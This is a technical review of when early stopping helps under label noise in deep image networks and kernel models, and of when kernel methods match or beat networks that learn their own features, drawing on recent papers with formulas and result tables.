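Large, deep image networks seem to gain little from stopping before they fit the noise, although in theory wide two-layer networks benefit from it. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained large, deep networks on noisy CIFAR-10 data until they had fitted every random label, and found that test error barely rose late in training.

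### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's training set has 7,000 photographs: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars, each labelled cat or dog at random. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them. During training, they tracked the test error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs, and the *memorisation error*, the share of training cars whose assigned label the network did not yet predict.

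The experiments compared a convolutional network with fixed random filters, trained ones with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks (ResNet-16 and the 28-layer WRN-28), whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per example. The trained networks ran for 1,500 passes through the data with squared loss, a constant step size, no weight decay and no altered copies of the images. Most curves average about 30 runs.

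With fixed filters, and in smaller or shallower trained networks, test error fell at first and then rose as the memorisation error approached zero. In the larger, deeper networks this rise almost disappeared. They reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every automobile, so stopping earlier would not have visibly reduced it. After 1,500 passes the outputs had the right signs, but the squared training error was still above zero, so the fit was not exact.

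Cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could store the random labels in features that respond only to cars, which no test image would activate. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs. About half of these labels are correct by chance, so roughly 10% of the whole training set is mislabelled. The table lists this and their other controls.

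| Change | Range | Result in the deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, scheduled step size, up to 2,000 passes | Test error settles on a plateau after the network fits all random labels |
| Optimiser | Adam, no momentum, half the step size, or batches of 1,024 | The large ones lose less after their best point than two-layer networks do |
| Training examples | 1,536 to 9,216 | Final test error stays close to the best |
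| Share of random labels | Up to 80% | Final test error stays close to the best, at a level that varies with the share |
| Random labels on cats and dogs | 20% of examples | Best test error comes after memorisation in larger networks, but some then get visibly worse under squared loss |

The last row is the fairest test of ordinary label noise, and its result is weaker than the result for cars. However, the plateau also appeared for randomly labeled cats and dogs when training used cross-entropy and altered copies of the images.

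All these comparisons are between different points in the same training run, so they do not measure how much random labels raise test error compared with clean ones. Raising the random share from 20% to 80% of 6,144 examples also cuts the number of clean examples from about 4,900 to 1,200, so either change could explain the higher test error. A flat curve is therefore compatible with tempered overfitting, which Mallinar and colleagues found in a 28-layer Wide ResNet as the training set grew.

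Other experiments did find a benefit from stopping early. Mallinar and colleagues' networks approached zero error on images of two digits only if they stopped early, and Aerni and colleagues' small-filter networks also did better when stopped early. The difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. On an easy task, a network that stops early makes almost no errors, so any damage from memorised labels is easy to see. Cats and dogs are hard to tell apart in tiny photographs, and errors from having too few examples may hide the same damage. The largest training set in the new experiments had 9,216 images, so a benefit that appears only with more data would also have gone unnoticed.

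### Learned features and fixed kernels on the same images

In an earlier study, *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) used the same mixture of animals and cars to compare learned features with fixed ones. They trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were randomly labelled automobiles. They then removed the output layer, froze the remaining features, and fitted a new linear output with a ridge penalty that ranged from zero to infinity. This shows whether the penalty that gives the best predictions on new animals also stops the network from reproducing the random labels.

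With random, untrained filters, the output layer reproduced the random labels when it had no ridge penalty, but the output layer with the lowest test error got many of them wrong. Training a two-layer network improved both its test error and its recall of the random labels, although some trade-off between fitting those labels and predicting well remained. With the features of a four-layer network, the output layer with the lowest test error reproduced every random label, so the trade-off was gone.

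This result is limited because the four-layer network had learned its features from the same random labels. Its hidden layers may already have separated the cars by their assigned labels, in which case even a strongly penalised output layer would reproduce those labels. The experiment shows that one set of features can support both tasks, but not how good the features would have been without the random labels.

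Farné and colleagues also tested fixed Gaussian kernels on a larger version of the data. These kernels have a parameter η, and a larger η makes similarity fall faster with distance. Without a ridge, the kernels memorised every training label, and test error was lowest at η of about 6.75. The lowest test error overall came from a well-chosen ridge and η of about 4.

### A kernel for which interpolation is the best stopping point

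The Rules-and-Facts model simplifies this conflict enough to solve it mathematically. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the number of examples n grows in proportion to the dimension d. With probability 1 − ε, a label follows a rule and equals the sign of u·x, where x is the input and u is a hidden direction. With probability ε, it is a "fact", a random +1 or −1 that the learner can only memorise.

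In this setting an inner-product kernel acts as a linear kernel of strength μ₁² plus a built-in ridge μ⋆² that comes from its spikes. The *kernel angle* measures the balance between the two:

γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆).

A nearly linear kernel has an angle close to π/2, and a kernel that consists mostly of spikes has an angle close to zero.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová follow gradient descent on such a kernel from its start to interpolation. Consider a principal direction of the training inputs with strength s, an eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d. After training time τ, in suitable units, the predictor has recovered the following share of the rule's linear part along that direction:

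s (1 − e^(−τ(s+b))) / (s + b), with b = μ⋆²/μ₁² = 1/tan²γ.

Training fits strong directions first. As τ grows, the share approaches s/(s + b), as in linear ridge regression with ridge b. The shape of each kernel therefore determines, before training starts, the ridge that training ends with.

The best value of that ridge depends on how noisy the labels are. Each label can be written as a(u·x) plus a remainder, with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π). The remainder has variance 1 − a², and includes both the random labels and the part of the sign function that a straight line misses. Ridge regression predicts best when the ridge equals the ratio of noise to signal,

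(1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The *critical angle* γ_c is the angle at which the built-in ridge has exactly this value:

γ_c = arctan( [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2) ).

With 10% random labels, the best ridge is π/(2 × 0.81) − 1, or about 0.939. The critical angle is then arctan(1.032), or about 0.255π (46 degrees). It falls to 0.220π with 20% random labels and to 0.131π with 50%, because the best ridge is larger when labels are noisier.

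The table gives the formulas' values for 10% random labels and n = 1.5d. Test error is the share of new inputs on which the predictor disagrees with the rule.

| Kernel | Angle | Built-in ridge b | Test error during training | Test error at interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | 0.45π | 0.03 | Falls, then rises | 28.7% |
| ReLU random features, infinite width | 0.33π | 0.36 | Falls, then rises | 25.1% |
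| Critical | 0.255π | 0.94 | Falls until the end | 24.6% |
| Mostly spikes | 0.10π | 9.5 | Falls until the end | 26.1% |

Above the critical angle, the built-in ridge is too small. The kernel learns the weak directions last, and in this case they add the most noise per unit of signal, so test error rises late in training and early stopping helps. Below the critical angle, the ridge is too large. The predictor still recovers too little of the rule at the end of training, so stopping earlier can only make it worse.

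Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that, at the critical angle, the interpolating predictor has a lower test error than any kernel in the family at any earlier time. This holds for every fixed ratio n/d, every share of random labels strictly between 0 and 1, and every fixed scale of the random starting coefficients. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the error is lowest only when the recovered share is proportional to s/(s + b), with b set to the best ridge. At any finite time, the exponential in the formula prevents the share from having this shape, whichever kernel is used. Only the critical kernel reaches it, at the end of training.

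The theorem is a strong counterexample to the idea that fitting noise must reduce accuracy. Unlike the theory of benign overfitting, it compares the interpolator with the model at every earlier point in training.

The gains are small, however. If training starts from zero, the best early-stopped error of kernels above the critical angle stays very close to 24.6%. Stopping at the right time lowers the error by about four percentage points for the nearly linear kernel but only half a point for the ReLU kernel. A tuned ridge brings both to exactly 24.6% without fitting the labels, so the critical kernel only matches the best regularised kernels in the family.

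Farné and colleagues also compare these kernels with the best possible method. With 10% random labels and n = 2.2d, the critical kernel's error is 20.8%, and the lowest possible error is 20.1%. As n grows, the kernel's error shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n), whatever its angle or ridge, while the lowest possible error shrinks in proportion to d/n. A network that learned the direction u might reach the faster rate and still memorise the random labels, but Farné and colleagues leave this open.

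The exact match between interpolation and the best prediction depends on using squared loss. With hinge loss, Farné and colleagues' numerical solutions always improve somewhat with a ridge penalty that stops the kernel from memorising everything.

### From the critical kernel to a deep network

Like the deep networks on cats and dogs, the critical kernel fits the random labels without a rise in test error. But the kernels below the critical angle also have no late rise, and they end with a higher error. A flat curve therefore shows that stopping earlier would not lower the network's test error, but not that the network has found the best representation.

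Models with fixed features can also reach their best test error after memorisation. In simulations with a fixed Gaussian kernel and large random starting coefficients, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that the predictor fitted nearly all the random labels long before it finished learning the rule. The starting coefficients obscured the rule until training removed them.

The theory also assumes data that are much simpler than photographs. The critical angle stays the same if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as no direction dominates and u has no special relation to the directions of high variance. In real images, the features that separate classes may well lie along those directions. Farné and colleagues tested two different kernels with the same values of μ₁ and μ⋆ on the animal and car images. The model predicts equal errors, but the errors differed, so a kernel's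 angle is not enough to predict its behaviour on images.

The largest gap in the explanation is feature learning. The theorem uses a kernel chosen before training, based on the known noise level. A deep network has to build its features from noisy labels, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not explain why this should produce a favourable balance.

### Why shallow networks gave the opposite answer

Two theories of shallow networks predict that fitting the noise eventually makes predictions worse. The table compares their assumptions with the image experiments.

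| | Montanari and Urbani | *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* | Boncoraglio and Zdeborová |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layers | Two | One, with a fixed output layer | Four to 28 in the networks without a late rise |
| Convolution | No | Yes, over two patches | Yes |
| Inputs | Gaussian, equal variance in all directions | One signal patch and one noise patch | Photographs |
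| Loss | Squared | Logistic | Squared or cross-entropy |
| Examples n and input dimension d | n far above d | d at least of order n² | n about 2.3 times d in the main experiment |
| Test inputs | Fresh | Reuse noise patches from training | Fresh |

The loss function cannot be the whole explanation, because the image experiments gave similar results with squared loss and cross-entropy. The photographs and convolution cannot fully explain the results either, because the two-layer convolutional network was trained on the same images as the deep networks and got worse late in training.

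That leaves depth as the most obvious candidate, but the networks in these experiments also differ in other ways. The two-layer network lacks the deeper networks' normalisation layers. It also begins by averaging neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another. With less detail for memorising individual images, it may have to distort the features it uses to recognise the animals. Testing a deep network with the averaging step, or a shallow one without it, would help to separate these causes.

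### Test error that rises and then falls again

In some networks, test error rises while the network fits the noise, then falls again if training continues. This is called *epoch-wise double descent* (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It complicates early stopping, because a user who stops when test error first rises misses the later fall.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers for up to a million epochs. They used all ten CIFAR-10 classes and changed 30% of the training labels to a wrong class.

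The seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images in its first 100 epochs. Its test loss then rose as it fitted the wrong labels, and began to fall again at about epoch 7,000. The three-layer network's test loss rose without recovering. The five-layer network's test loss neither rose nor showed a second descent. By the end, all three had fitted the clean and the wrong labels about equally well, so fitting wrong labels does not by itself determine how test loss changes.

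These networks have no convolution, which suggests that depth or size can help without it. The experiment does not separate the effects of depth and size, because the seven-layer network has about 14 million weights and the others have about 9 million and 4 million. When there is a second descent, stopping late is better only if the second minimum is lower than the first.

For each class, Kubo and colleagues compared the hidden neurons' average activity on correctly labelled images with that on mislabelled ones. These averages moved apart as the networks learned the wrong labels, most of all in the layers near the output. Correctly classified test images produced activity similar to that of correctly labelled training images. This fits the idea that a network can store exceptions separately from the features it uses for new images. But the separation was about as strong in the five-layer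 network as in the seven-layer one, so it cannot explain why only the seven-layer network recovered.

Other experiments suggest that label noise harms the output layer more than the hidden features. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracked both during epoch-wise double descent. A new linear classifier, fitted to the hidden features and scored on clean labels, was more accurate than the network's own output, so the features contained information that the output layer did not use. But while test accuracy was falling, the new classifier stopped improving and other measures of feature quality got worse. Without label noise, both the double descent and these signs of damage to the features disappeared.

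In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared fully trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took each image's nearest neighbour according to one network's features and checked whether it was also close according to another's. In networks with far more weights than they needed to fit the data, moderate label noise hardly changed the hidden features by this measure, but it changed the values just before the final class probabilities much more.

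This robustness may not be a benefit of feature learning. By the same measure, features learned from correct labels and random features predicted each other's neighbours well in the widest networks. Moderate label noise may therefore leave the features intact because training hardly moves them from their random start. When all the labels were random, however, the hidden features did change, and they became less informative than random features.

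## When does a kernel method match or beat a feature-learning network?

Most lower bounds for kernel methods assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, that the target has structure the kernel does not encode, and that the kernel is fixed in advance. When one of these assumptions fails, a kernel method can match or beat a feature-learning network. Kernel methods also do well on small data sets, where a network may have too few examples to learn useful features.

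### Inputs that vary mostly along the relevant directions

Ghorbani and colleagues study the *spiked covariates model*, in which the target depends on only d₀ of the d input directions. The inputs have variance r² along each of these directions and variance 1 along each of the others. The learner is not given the d₀ directions.

For a smooth rotationally invariant kernel, the sample complexity then depends on an *effective dimension*,

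d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

instead of d. If n lies well between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns the target's polynomial part up to degree ℓ and nothing above it. With r = 1, this is the d^ℓ bound for inputs that vary equally in all directions.

A quadratic target shows where the two terms come from. There are about d₀²/2 products of two relevant coordinates, and the kernel needs roughly that many examples to estimate their coefficients. To learn a product, the kernel also needs n times the product's eigenvalue to exceed its built-in ridge, which is of order one. The eigenvalue is about r⁴/d², so n must exceed roughly (d/r²)².

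The table shows the sample sizes for d = 10,000 and d₀ = 100, without constants and logarithms.

| Variance r² | Effective dimension | Samples for a quadratic target | Samples for a target of degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 100 | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

At r² = 100, the kernel needs about 10,000 samples to learn a quadratic target, instead of 100 million. Increasing r² further doesn't reduce that number, because the kernel already does as well as it would if it were given only the 100 relevant directions. But it still weights those directions equally, so if the target depends on only one of them, a network that finds that direction can need fewer samples.

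Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem for networks covers only how many neurons are needed to represent the target, and that number does not depend on r². To compare sample sizes, they ran simulations with d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and a target of degree 4. When they measured n in powers of d_eff, the tangent kernel's error followed nearly the same curve for different values of r². A network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower error. Its error also rose as r² fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the theory does not explain why.

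### Tests on images

Images have a similar structure. Low spatial frequencies, the broad areas of light and dark, contain most of their variance and most of the information about what they show. Ghorbani and colleagues proposed this as the reason kernels do well on some image data.

"When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?" compared a two-layer network with its linearised versions and the corresponding kernels on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. All of them had similar accuracy on the original images. The paper then added random noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which made the inputs vary more evenly across directions but left the lowest frequencies clean. As the noise grew, the kernels and linearised models lost accuracy quickly, while the network lost much less.

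They repeated the test on 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cats. Without noise, the network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the tangent kernel. When the noise had three times the norm of the image, the gap was 4.5 points.

A further test replaced the low frequencies with noise of the same mean and covariance, so the remaining information about the class lay in directions of low variance. Fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST again lost accuracy much more slowly than their tangent kernels. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did too, even though the theorem does not cover convolutional kernels.

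### Smooth targets with no special directions

Learning features can make predictions worse when the target does not depend on only a few directions. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) compared the kernel and feature-learning regimes of fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with training sets of about 100 to 10,000 images. They used the exact tangent kernel for the first regime and averaged the outputs of networks 1,000 neurons wide for the second. The kernel regime gave lower test error on all three data sets.

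The proposed explanation is that the learned features are too sparse. The analysis covers two-layer ReLU networks that fit noiseless labels with the smallest sum of absolute second-layer weights. Weak weight decay also favours such solutions. However wide the network is, its solution uses at most n distinct neurons, where n is the number of training points. A ReLU neuron has a kink wherever w·x = 0, so the network's output has up to n creases, each running across the whole input space. The tangent kernel averages over neurons pointing in all directions, which smooths out the creases and leaves kinks only at the training inputs and the points opposite them.

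For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a random target with no preferred direction, Petrini and colleagues calculate that the test error falls as n^(−β), with

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel,

β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the feature-learning network.

Here ν measures how smooth the target is. The kernel and the network have the same rate for rough targets, where 2ν is at most d + 2. For a very smooth target in five dimensions, the exponent β is 2.5 for the kernel and 1.75 for the network, so ten times as many examples reduce the kernel's error about 300-fold and the network's about 56-fold. As d grows, the exponents approach 2 for the kernel and 1 for the network.

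These rates apply when n is large and the dimension is fixed. The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations with a constant target in two, three and five dimensions agree with it. A constant is an unusually hard target for these networks because their neurons have no offsets, and a single neuron with an offset could represent it. Simulations with random targets of varying smoothness, which avoid this problem, also support the formulas.

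For images, Petrini and colleagues attribute the higher error to sensitivity to small, smooth distortions that move each pixel by about one position. Such distortions rarely change what a picture shows, so a good predictor should hardly react to them. They measured how much each network's output changed under these distortions, relative to how much it changed under random noise of the same size. This ratio was lower in the kernel regime on all three data sets. The result fits their explanation but does not establish that sensitivity to distortions causes the higher error.

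The finding does not apply to modern convolutional networks, which do better when they learn features. Training makes these networks less sensitive to distortions, but Petrini and colleagues leave open why sparse features reduce this sensitivity.

### Small data sets

With few examples, even a convolutional network can do slightly worse than its kernel. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, compared the test accuracy of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, with that of convolutional tangent kernels after training on small random samples of CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for the 14-layer kernel.

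| Training images | ResNet-34 | Convolutional tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| 80 | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The kernel's advantage is largest at 320 images and is gone by 1,280. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which such kernels have an error 6 to 8 percentage points higher than that of the corresponding finite networks on the full data set.

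Arora and colleagues suggest that kernels do well on small samples because their predictions vary less. Kernel regression has no random starting weights, whereas a network's predictions differ from one training run to the next. A few hundred labels may also be too few for a network to improve much on its starting features. In the theory of hidden directions, finding a direction takes at least on the order of d examples when inputs vary equally in all directions, and d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Real images vary unevenly, so this is only a rough guide.

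On 90 small classification tasks with tabular data, the tangent kernel averaged 81.95% accuracy, random forests (averages of many decision trees) averaged 81.56%, and networks averaged about 81%. The kernel beat networks with standard starting weights on 50 data sets and lost on 27. The differences between the kernel and the network were usually small and never exceeded five points.

A later comparison, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022), shows a wider gap on 121 tabular data sets, a few with as many as 130,000 examples.

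| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kernel that learns features | 85.37% |
| Fixed Laplace kernel | 83.76% |
| Fixed tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

Both fixed kernels beat the network. The kernel that learns features did even better, and its gains over the fixed Laplace kernel came mostly on the larger data sets. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where learned features began to help only with more data.

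### Kernels that learn features

The best method in this comparison is the *recursive feature machine*. It is a kernel method whose measure of distance adapts to the labels. The distance between two inputs is

‖x − x′‖_M = √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)),

where M is a d × d matrix that starts as the identity. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel predictor f̂ to the labels, using the current distance.
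2. Replace M with the *average gradient outer product* of f̂,

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f̂(xᵢ) ∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The gradient ∇f̂(x) lists how fast the prediction changes with each input coordinate. If f̂ were a single-index function φ(u·x), every gradient would be a multiple of u and M would be a multiple of uuᵀ. The distance between two inputs would then depend only on how much they differ along u. The first predictor never has exactly this form, so M initially gives u only some extra weight. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes a common variant that takes the square root of M at each update.

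In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, with a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The kernel fitted every training label from the first iteration, when its test accuracy was 55.8%. Later iterations raised the test accuracy to 100% as M put more weight on the star's pixels.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose that fully connected networks learn features in nearly the same way. Their *neural feature ansatz* is that, for a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW becomes proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on the 121 tabular data sets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They prove the relation only in special cases, such as training one layer at a time under simplifying assumptions. *The Features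 at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes an alternative derived from first principles.

### Finding the directions before predicting well

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain how a poor first predictor can still improve the kernel. Their targets are polynomials that depend on a fixed number of directions, and their inputs are random ±1 vectors of dimension d. When the number of samples n is between d^p and d^(p+1), an ordinary kernel learns only the part of the target up to degree p. If that part varies along every relevant direction, the leading eigenvectors of M converge to those directions as d grows.

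One of their test targets is

f⋆(x) = h₁(u·x) + h₄(u·x)/√24,

where half the variance is linear and half has degree 4. At d = 100, a thousand examples lie halfway between d and d² on a logarithmic scale. The kernel should then learn the linear part, whose gradient is u everywhere, and miss the rest. A fixed kernel would need roughly four million examples to learn the degree-4 part. In simulations at d = 100, the first fit's leading direction came close to u while its test error was still large. Further iterations then reduced the error.

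The theorem allows label noise and, for most common kernels, a ridge of zero, so the first predictor can fit every wrong label and still reveal the relevant directions. This is because, by a rough calculation, the spike that fits the noise at a training input has a gradient of size only about 1/√d there, pointing along the input. Different inputs point in different directions, so the noise's contributions to M are spread thinly over many directions, while the signal's contributions all fall along the relevant ones.

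A single update does not remove the irrelevant directions. For a linear part of unit size, d = 10,000 and a million examples, the theorem's settings increase the variance along u by a factor of about 11 relative to the other directions. The spiked covariates formula then gives an effective dimension of about 900, down from 10,000. Zhu and colleagues conjecture a smaller reduction, to about 3,200 in this example. They have not proved how well the second fit predicts, so the theorem covers the improvement in the features but not the sample complexity of the whole algorithm.

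The guarantee is also weaker than the best ones for networks. For the target (u·x)² − 1, the first informative degree is 2, so the theorem requires more than d² examples, as an ordinary kernel does, whereas a suitably trained network needs about d. The theorem excludes targets such as x₁x₂, in which single coordinates carry too much of the relevant subspace, although the simulations suggest the method works more widely.

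*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that recursive feature machines did clearly worse than neural networks on modular arithmetic, such as addition modulo 61, when some training labels were wrong or some types of example were overrepresented. Transforming the training labels before fitting closed some or all of the gap. The two methods can therefore learn similar features from clean data but differ in how well they handle noise.

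### Training the projection and the predictor together

Instead of updating the distance from gradients, a kernel method can treat it as something to optimise. Huang, Labarrière and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression*, use the kernel

k(Bx, Bx′),

where k is an ordinary kernel and B is a matrix that maps the d input coordinates to d₀ new ones. They choose B and the kernel coefficients together to minimise the training error plus a ridge penalty. For any fixed B this is ordinary kernel ridge regression. With B free, the method resembles a network whose first layer is linear.

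If the target depends on d₀ directions and the kernel k has s continuous derivatives, the excess error falls at a rate close to

n^(−s/(d₀ + s))

for targets that fit the kernel well. The input dimension d does not appear in the exponent, only in a factor in front. With d = 1,000, d₀ = 3 and s = 3, the rate is close to n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes about four times as many examples. For general functions with three derivatives in 1,000 dimensions, the best possible worst-case rate is n^(−6/1006), and halving the error takes about 10⁵⁰ times as many.

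This comparison holds the target's smoothness fixed as d grows. The theorem scales all inputs to length at most 1. If the inputs are spread evenly over many directions, u·x is about 1/√d, and a target that varies appreciably over that range must be very steep. Its kernel norm grows with d, which can increase the number of examples needed. Donhauser and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier guarantees for fixed kernels.

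The guarantee also applies to the best possible B, and finding it is a non-convex problem. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the kernel matrix, their two algorithms converge to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be the global minimum. In some runs, one algorithm got stuck at a poor solution that the other escaped. Learning the features inside a kernel therefore does not remove the computational barriers that networks face.

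The simulations used 50 input coordinates and three relevant directions. Accuracy was much lower when B had fewer than three rows. More than three rows often worked better than exactly three, and 20 worked well on the larger training sets. The extra rows probably make optimisation easier, much as extra neurons do in a network.

### Fixed features and learned features

Researchers can separate the effect of learned features from the choice of predictor by training a network and then using its features in a kernel method. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) does this for a network that predicts the temperature at which materials become superconducting. In one comparison, the network's error was 2.11 K. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 K with the trained network's tangent kernel and 21.7 K with the untrained network's. Both kernel predictors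 use the same regression method and architecture, so nearly all of the difference between their errors comes from training.

Features learned on one task can also help a kernel on another. Arora and colleagues took image features from a network trained on ImageNet and used them to classify new types of image from a few labelled examples. Replacing the usual linear classifier with a convolutional tangent kernel consistently improved accuracy.

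Sample complexity therefore depends more on whether the features are fixed or learned than on whether the model is a kernel method or a network. A network in the kernel regime is subject to the same lower bounds as its kernel, whereas a recursive feature machine avoids them by using the labels to change its kernel. Learning features helps less when the inputs already vary mostly along the relevant directions, and for smooth targets that depend on every direction, a fully connected network can do better if its features stay fixed.
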